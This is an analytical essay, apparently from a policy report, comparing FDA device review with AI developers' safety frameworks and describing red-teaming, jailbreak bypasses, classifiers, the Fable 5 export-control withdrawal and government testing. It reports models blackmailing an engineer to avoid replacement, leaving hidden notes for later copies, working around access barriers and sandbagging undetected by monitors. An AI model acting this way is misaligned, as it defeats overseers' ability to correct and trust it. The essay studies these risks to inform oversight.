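Recalls only concern devices that passed review, but a dispute over radiology software gives some idea of what FDA catches during review. In October 2025, a petition on behalf of the company Harrison.ai asked FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Manufacturers would have assessed the risks of their own products and decided how to monitor them after sale. FDA refused the request on 1 April 2026.

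Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes FDA's reasons for rejecting those arguments. FDA argued that a company with one clearance may not know how to develop its next product, because each task needs its own data and tests. FDA had looked at all the submissions it cleared over several years for one type of this software, and it had put every one on hold at least partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many came from companies that already had a clearance for similar software. The holds suggest that experienced companies often submit inadequate evidence, though they don't prove that the products were dangerous.

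The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective. FDA replied that the right answer is often unknown when the software gives its output. If a program marks a spot on a mammogram, a doctor may need a biopsy to learn whether it is cancer. FDA listed another Federal Register notice on exempting this software on 16 September, so the April letter may not be its final position.

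### Whether general-purpose AI could have the same kind of review

The main attraction of applying FDA's model to general-purpose AI is that the developer has to make the case for release. Under a licensing system, the invented chatbot Wren would stay unreleased until its developer had answered the reviewer's questions, so a missing test would delay the release instead of exposing the public to an untested product. The agency would also see submissions from every developer and could learn which tests work. Such review need not stop an industry from releasing new products. By IntuitionLabs' count of FDA's list, the agency authorised 335 AI devices in 2025, up from 226 in 2023.

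But nearly all of those devices went through 510(k), which would be a poor fit for frontier models. If a developer could compare each new model with its last one, each might count as equivalent despite a small gain in hacking skill. The tenth model could then be far more dangerous than the first without any reviewer having asked whether the total increase was acceptable. Premarket approval avoids this problem, but too few AI devices have gone through it to show much about how it would work on a large scale.

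A deeper objection is that general-purpose AI has no single intended use to test against. Plover's reviewers know that it marks wrist X-rays, and radiologists can judge whether the marks are right. Wren's users may want a poem, tax advice or a computer virus. Its developer must choose a task before stating an error rate, and no set of tests represents everything people will ask.

FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI as of September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). In August, FDA published a discussion paper on how it might review such devices. *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, explains that FDA is concerned that the limits on a device's intended use are uncertain and doubts that exhaustive testing would be practical.

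In a discussion paper on generative AI, FDA considers an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first take benchmark tests of its medical knowledge, safety and communication, and the company would then confirm its performance in realistic clinical conditions. FDA might also accept more uncertainty before sale if the device is monitored more closely afterwards. The paper has no legal force and is open for comment until 19 October 2026. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach would almost certainly need new legislation.

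The comparison with doctors has limits. A doctor who can answer hard exam questions will rarely fail easy ones, but a language model may pass the exam and then mishandle a simple case because the patient described it oddly. Doctors also train under supervision and usually work in one specialty, whereas Wren has none.

One reply to the objection is that the law could name a few severe hazards and require the developer to show that the risk from each is acceptably low. A reviewer would then not have to decide whether Wren is safe for every purpose. For example, reviewers could ask whether Wren gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, or whether it can break into a company's network on its own. Neither question depends on whether most customers use Wren for poetry or for tax advice.

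This reply answers much of the objection, but only for the hazards on the list. The tests would not show whether Wren gives sound medical advice or treats job applicants fairly. Their results would also be harder to interpret than Plover's, because a radiologist can confirm whether a wrist is broken, but nobody can safely let a novice build a weapon to see whether the chatbot's instructions work. Reviewers would have to use substitutes, such as harmless laboratory tasks. Someone would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable and keep the list up to date, since reviewers would not test for a hazard nobody had thought of.

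## Red-teaming and release decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI judge their models against short lists of severe hazards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are safety frameworks, written policies that specify which capabilities require which safeguards before a model is used or released. Each company writes its own framework, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release the model. Outside testers supply evidence for that decision.

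### From a test to a decision

The process starts with a threat model, an account of who might use the AI system to do harm and what help they would need. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) summarises one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers have basic scientific training, and Anthropic expects them to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A trick that extracts one forbidden answer would be of little use to them, so they would need a universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in the field and still produces detailed, correct answers.

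The threat model leads red-teamers to look for universal jailbreaks, so if it is wrong, they are looking for the wrong attacks. Anthropic concedes that someone might get a usable plan from a short exchange and that its protection is weaker against such threats.

The developer then measures what the model can do. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. No test measures that directly, so OpenAI uses substitute tests and sets an indicative threshold for each. Whether a model reaches a threshold can depend on how the scorer treats refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 60 questions on practical laboratory knowledge, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra, the company's flagship model, scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a success,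 the score rose to 90%. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology.

If a model is near a threshold, the developer adds safeguards and red-teamers attack them. Anthropic ran a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. They needed an average of about 50 hours. The classifiers Anthropic later put into use are smaller and set to block fewer legitimate requests, so they may be easier to get past than the ones tested.

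Anthropic's bug bounty and other red-teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company reports that it has a remedy for each. Adjusting a classifier often takes one to ten days. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against each new model to check that earlier repairs still work.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its Frontier Red Team wrote a report on the model's capabilities and a second internal team criticised it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided which safeguards the model required, overseen by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects part of the board. Outsiders had no vote. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind this process. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, also without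 a vote from outsiders.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to look for blind spots in its own testing of Claude Opus 4. Apollo tested an early checkpoint in invented scenarios, and in most of them it told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), Apollo found more strategic deception in this checkpoint than in any other frontier model it had studied. The checkpoint sometimes continued a deception when questioned. In some runs it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself or tried to write self-spreading malware.

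Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but it still advised Anthropic not to deploy the checkpoint publicly or internally.

Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour and attributed it mostly to a simpler fault. The checkpoint was far too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, partly because Anthropic had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of the training. After restoring the dataset and making several other changes, Anthropic judged the final model about as cautious as earlier models when given such instructions.

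Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied on similar scenarios of its own and concluded that the model's behaviour was now "roughly in line with other deployed models". In *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic called the decision not to bring Apollo back "a strange choice", but considered companies that admit no such risks far worse.

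Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and Apollo's advice concerned a checkpoint that customers never received. But Anthropic had hired Apollo because its own tests might miss something, and it then used its own tests to show that the fix had worked. Those tests had also found problems. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It threatened to expose him in 84% of runs, even when the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model's only other option was to accept replacement.

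Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 standard because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. That precaution addressed a different risk from the one Apollo had raised. Apollo's advice was not binding, but Anthropic published it, so outsiders can debate it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies, including Apple. According to MacRumors (2026), it did so because the model can find critical software vulnerabilities and could also exploit them. The selected companies can repair their own products before attackers have a tool of similar strength.

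The partners still receive a dangerous capability, so the safety of a limited release depends on how carefully Anthropic chooses them and how well they protect their accounts. Government testers also examined Mythos Preview, but Anthropic decided to limit its release.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

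Before it had settled the question, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It already had reason to be cautious because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation that did not involve Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

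Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the material was in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days on this test.

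OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They could supervise but not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, though the experts later found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

The outside evidence was a little less alarming. Irregular, a security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI designated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, although Irregular's results could have supported an argument for keeping it below that threshold.

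The designation allowed OpenAI to release Astra only if it judged its safeguards sufficient for a model at that level. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. In its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, although it warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Gray Swan, an outside red-teaming company, hid malicious instructions in material that Astra would read while it worked. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for Sol.

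OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, and over the following days to paying customers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that only a small group of trusted testers kept access to the most powerful cyber functions. The system card shows the effect of this restriction on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real. The ordinary version completed 2.4% of the tasks, while Daybreak Blue, the version for approved defenders, completed 92%.

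The Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership found the safeguards sufficient. Apollo, Irregular, the non-profit SecureBio and the UK's AI Security Institute had all tested some version of the model by then, but none of them could have stopped the release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving the model because it had sometimes taken unauthorised actions in internal tests.

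The system card for the earlier Astra describes one of OpenAI's tests for this. A model working on a task meets a barrier, such as a message denying it access to a file, and the testers record whether it respects the barrier or looks for a way around it. Sol looked for a way around in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI released Astra with that rate, noting that most of the situations were low-stakes and that other safeguards would probably stop many of the attempts.

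Failing some of the time does not automatically prevent a model's release, so it would be useful to know how much worse GPT-6.1 did and where OpenAI drew the line. GPT-6.1 is the only one of the four releases that a developer abandoned. The reported reason came from internal tests, with no mention of outside advice. The decision is evidence against the idea that companies always find a reason to ship, but it is little help in predicting the next one.

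### Thresholds that the developer can change

A weakness of thresholds that companies set for themselves is that they can change them. Anthropic did something close to this in February 2026. Its earlier policy included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the new policy dropped this pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

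A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company stops and the others continue, the world gets the same dangerous models a little later, from developers who may care less about safety. But under the new condition, Anthropic has no obligation to pause when the race is close, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether the condition is met, since a "significant lead" depends on what competitors have not yet released.

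A developer can also relax a standard without rewriting it. Anthropic's old policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that a stricter reader could demand protection on every path. It argued that nobody has solid statistics for calculating a target, and that the downsides of perfect protection would far outweigh its benefits. I think that reading is reasonable.

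The trouble is that Anthropic settled what the standard meant in the same report that found the standard met.

OpenAI announced changes to its framework during Astra's review. It said that dangerous models now pose risks during training, and that it wanted rules for that stage too. It also replaced two of its three tests for the Critical level in biology with three new ones. In one of the old tests, a label in the computer environment revealed the number of correct answers, and some checkpoints detected this. Astra was below the Critical threshold on both the old and new tests, so the switch did not change the result for Astra.

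Tests stop being useful over time, so companies need to be able to replace them. The FDA has the same problem with devices that change after clearance, and handles it by agreeing on the pass mark in advance. OpenAI did not need anyone else's agreement to set its new biology thresholds, which it chose through internal discussion and, for at least two of the tests, a survey of 14 outside experts.

Still, the frameworks seem to constrain the companies that write them. OpenAI delayed its flagship model for weeks because of a threshold it had set itself, and it estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

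### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well because it has noticed it is being tested may behave differently with customers. Apollo had three days to test Astra, with access to the model's chain of thought for two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, in about half of Apollo's samples, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo believed that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

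OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by using 54,218 real tasks from its employees' past coding sessions. It had Astra and Sol each produce the next step, with another model simulating the tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. References to possibly being in a test appeared in 9.6% of tasks for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had made such a reference, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

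This is a good reply, but it only removes the suspicions that a model writes down. Astra writes shorter reasoning than Sol and is much better at controlling what goes into it. In one set of tests, researchers told the models to follow a rule while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about a thousand tokens (short pieces of text) long, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. If Astra doesn't mention a test in its reasoning, that is therefore weaker evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

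A model may also misbehave because it takes its environment to be simulated. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered this possibility in simulations, but the institute could not yet tell how much this affected its behaviour. If Astra broke the rules only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the bad results would be less worrying. But the institute pointed to earlier incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then went beyond their permitted scope.

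Anthropic made a different argument for Claude Opus 4. Its reviewers spent dozens of hours reading transcripts, and the only attempts at self-preservation they found were blatant. Anthropic reasoned that if the model had also been hiding subtler attempts, some would have been clumsy enough to catch. This argument works for a model that is bad at concealment, as Claude Opus 4 was in Anthropic's tests, but it would be less convincing for Astra.

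Sandbagging is a more direct threat, because it could keep a model below a threshold. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this ability to sandbag undetected among its main findings. OpenAI conceded in the system card that it would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

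OpenAI replies that Astra was instructed to do this, and that its other evaluations show Astra is more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the long reasoning that a difficult task requires.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, hardly affects the cyber decision, because a model cannot fake a working attack on a browser and Astra had already received the highest rating. It does raise doubts about the two categories in which Astra scored low enough to avoid stricter treatment. OpenAI rated it below Critical in biology and below High in the ability to speed up AI research.

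## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

The outside testers who examined Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra had no power to stop either release, but in June 2026 the US government showed that it could remove a model already on sale. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, an export control order led the company to switch the model off worldwide for almost three weeks.

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, with its cyber safeguards lifted. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that send requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happens in fewer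 than 5% of sessions.

The classifiers block access to substantial cyber capabilities. Anthropic tested whether the model could turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks on a test version of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections. Without safeguards, the model succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would therefore give any customer roughly the cyber capabilities Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

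### Red-teaming before launch

The UK's AI Security Institute attacked the final launch version of the cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, it had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, including how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several malicious steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute was still working on this when Anthropic released the model. It warned that these times did not measure the strength of the safeguards, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test in a short time.

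Anthropic also ran a bug bounty with Gray Swan. In the public part, people attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours, and had found two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks. A private competition against Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Anthropic concedes that participants could not use the programming interface to automate their attacks, and could not rewind a conversation after a block. Attackers outside the competition would not necessarily face those limits.

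Several firms also tested mostly the modified Opus 4.8. Trajectory Labs exploited a Firefox vulnerability with a method that took five days to adapt to the launch safeguards. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware and failed. ALICE found that borderline requests were blocked inconsistently, but it could not complete any of the tasks. Another partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single requests.

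Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by launch day, though Anthropic acknowledged that the UK institute had made progress towards one. The company expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. This was a modest expectation for a product that would be on sale for months, and Anthropic was relying on monitoring and quick repairs to deal with attacks that got through.

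### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards for some cybersecurity tasks. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

The government learned of the report. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a meeting between Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy and officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. President Trump approved the restrictions soon afterwards.

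Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, claimed Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. Public evidence does not settle the matter, but both accounts could be true if Anthropic knew about the bypass and did not think it needed fixing.

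At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without government approval. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

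The government had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the provisions behind the order concern military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia. Using them to require a licence for every foreign person in the world was unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the more basic question of whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

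### What the two sides claimed

The government has made only an outline of its case public. According to Fortune (2026), officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Commerce Under Secretary Kessler told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, according to S&P Global. None of these statements includes technical evidence that the bypass was dangerous.

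Anthropic claimed that the bypass was narrow and that other available models could do the same things. It tested the second claim and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Withdrawing Fable 5 does little to stop an attacker who can get the same help from Haiku without a jailbreak.

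A defender of the order could reply that this comparison covers only the tasks in the report. Fable 5 has more hacking skill than those tasks revealed, whereas Haiku does not, and a technique that produced easy results in a short study might produce harder ones for someone who kept trying. This would also explain why an administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

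Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. The company's published comparison does not include the direct test of this claim, which would be to try the technique on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do.

### Which claims outsiders checked

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic sent it to her. She and colleagues created the Pentagon's first bug bounty, and she serves on a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she judged that the model had done ordinary defensive work and called the order misguided. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. She also said that Anthropic was not paying her, according to The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison (2026).

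Her reading is an independent check on what the report describes, though Anthropic chose her. She does not say that she reran the tests, so the detailed comparison with other models still depends on Anthropic's work.

According to Anthropic, CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That judgment concerns the safeguards as a whole, which could be very strong and still have one serious gap. On 26 June, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the severity of the bypass as still contested.

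The government's timing is puzzling. Anthropic's system card described the UK institute's jailbreak on launch day. The jailbreak got the model to answer questions about exploitation and sometimes worked over several steps. Judging by the public descriptions, it seems at least as serious as what Amazon found. Amazon's report may contain something those descriptions leave out, or a warning from a large company's chief executive may have received more attention than a passage on page 66 of a system card.

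### The return and its conditions

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. But the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted something like this when she wrote that any attempted fix would only weaken the model for defenders.

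The government kept some control. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Anthropic agreed to work with officials on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models, and to tell them about malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, continuing work it linked to an executive order of 2 June. These promises have more force than most voluntary ones because Anthropic has seen what a dissatisfied government can do.

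In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Its safeguards are meant to block the same risky exchanges as before, but Anthropic now lets the model do some vulnerability discovery, which is close to the work at issue in June.

### What a clean red-team result can show

Before launch, much of the evidence for Fable 5's safeguards consisted of failed attacks. To see how much such evidence can establish, suppose red-teamers attack an invented chatbot, Wren, 300 times and its safeguard holds every time. If the safeguard fails in a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^300. For a failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

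A higher failure rate would make the clean result even less likely. The testers can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but the true rate could still be just under that. The limit after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*, which would be about 0.15% for the 2,000 submissions in Anthropic's private competition. At that rate, 100,000 attempts by customers would produce about 150 successes.

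The second calculation starts from a known failure rate. If a safeguard blocks 99% of independent attempts, the probability that it blocks 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the probability of at least one failure is about 63%. After 300 attempts, the probability of at least one failure is about 95%. Such a safeguard may stop a casual user, but it is likely to fail against an attacker who makes hundreds of attempts.

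Both calculations assume that the result of one attempt does not affect the next, but real attackers learn from their attempts. When Wren refuses a request, they change the wording, and when something works, they can reuse it or share it with friends. An attacker's hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first.

The assumption can also fail in the developer's favour. An attacker who sends the same request 100 times may get the same block every time, and Wren's developer may close his account after the tenth. An average can also hide large differences between requests. A classifier that missed every request of one kind and caught the other 99 kinds would block 99% of an even mixture. An attacker who needed the missed kind would still succeed on the first try, while one who needed any other kind would never succeed. The 63% figure is therefore a useful warning about repeated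 attempts, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a particular attacker will succeed.

Testers may learn little more from three hundred rewordings of one trick than from a single attempt. Their skill also matters. In the public bounty for Fable 5's safeguards, 100,000 attempts produced two narrow jailbreaks, a success rate of 0.002%, while the UK institute found a jailbreak within hours. The results are not directly comparable, because the bounty required people to complete whole tasks and the institute's first success involved single questions. But it would clearly be a mistake to treat 0.002% as a skilled team's chance of success.

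### Why a bypass may do little harm

In these calculations, an attempt succeeds if it gets past the safeguard, regardless of what the attacker gains. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A programmer who gets a blocked debugging question answered has bypassed the safeguard, but may have learned nothing he couldn't have learned from a weaker model.

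A serious cyberattack, like the weapons projects in Anthropic's threat model, usually takes many steps, from finding a weakness to avoiding detection. A jailbreak that helps with one step may not help with the rest. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 conversations for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests, so it may be able to stop an attacker even after a first jailbreak succeeds.

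This argument is weaker when one answer is enough to do damage, so the number of bypasses alone cannot show how dangerous they are. A jailbreak that worked once and revealed an unknown flaw in software used by thousands of hospitals could matter more than one that got answers to a hundred textbook questions.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale is meant to give companies and governments a common way to judge a finding. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

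| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | Weaker public models can do the same | It greatly speeds up an expert's work |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort needed to turn the technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
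| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Reviewers cannot lower the provisional level but may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix or if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software.

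Researchers can report jailbreaks through the programme that Anthropic opened on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Under the proposal, Anthropic would confirm each finding, score its severity and use that level to decide how urgently to respond. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, the company would start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Anthropic also plans to have staff watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The proposal describes no specific response for the lower levels, and it does not specify when a company should withdraw a model or who would decide.

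The scale alone would not have resolved the dispute over Fable 5. On Anthropic's account, the capability gain was zero or close to it, so the Amazon finding would probably have been scored CJS-0. Officials who believed that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities would have scored it higher. Still, the scale makes clear that Anthropic and the officials needed to agree on the size of the capability gain.

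Because the score measures the gain over existing tools, it can also change when the model has not. Anthropic's draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have scored high, but today it would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. That is reasonable for an old flaw that defenders know about. But if one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model become less severe on this scale, even though the total danger has grown.

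CNAS proposes different criteria for grading a jailbreak: how universal it is, how dangerous the information it unlocks is, how many people can obtain it, and whether it works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task. The last criterion would distinguish the UK institute's early success with single questions from its unfinished work on long tasks. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to do the grading by reproducing each reported attack and trying it on models from across the industry. They would then match the response to the risk, from a simple repair to cutting off public access. Such a process could have tested Anthropic's comparison with other models before the government decided whether to restrict Fable 5.

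## Government testing in the United Kingdom and the United States

Two government bodies already do some of the testing that CNAS proposed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. An executive order had directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Most of the centre's work predates the change.

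### What developers give the testers

Neither body can compel a developer to hand over a model. During Joe Biden's presidency, the leading AI companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with the new American centre, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report carried by América TeVé. AISI's blog describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025, and a May 2026 partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and later that year they examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment.

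Developers give AISI much more access than a customer gets. It has received unreleased model checkpoints and versions with some safety filters disabled. It has also attacked the monitors that frontier companies run internally.

AISI has had little time to test some models before their release. It had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it was still red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards when Anthropic released the model.

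AISI publishes many of its results, but often after the model's public release. It released its own account of its GPT-6 Astra evaluation 25 days after launch, although OpenAI's system card also covered the evaluation, as Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes. CAISI used to publish safety reports on certain AI systems but abruptly stopped, and Congress began asking why in August 2026.

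A developer that disliked a report could decline to share its next model. This gives AISI a reason to be tactful, even though no developer pays it.

### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

In April 2026, AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could break into computer networks on its own. AISI started with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model finds and exploits a weakness in a small system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

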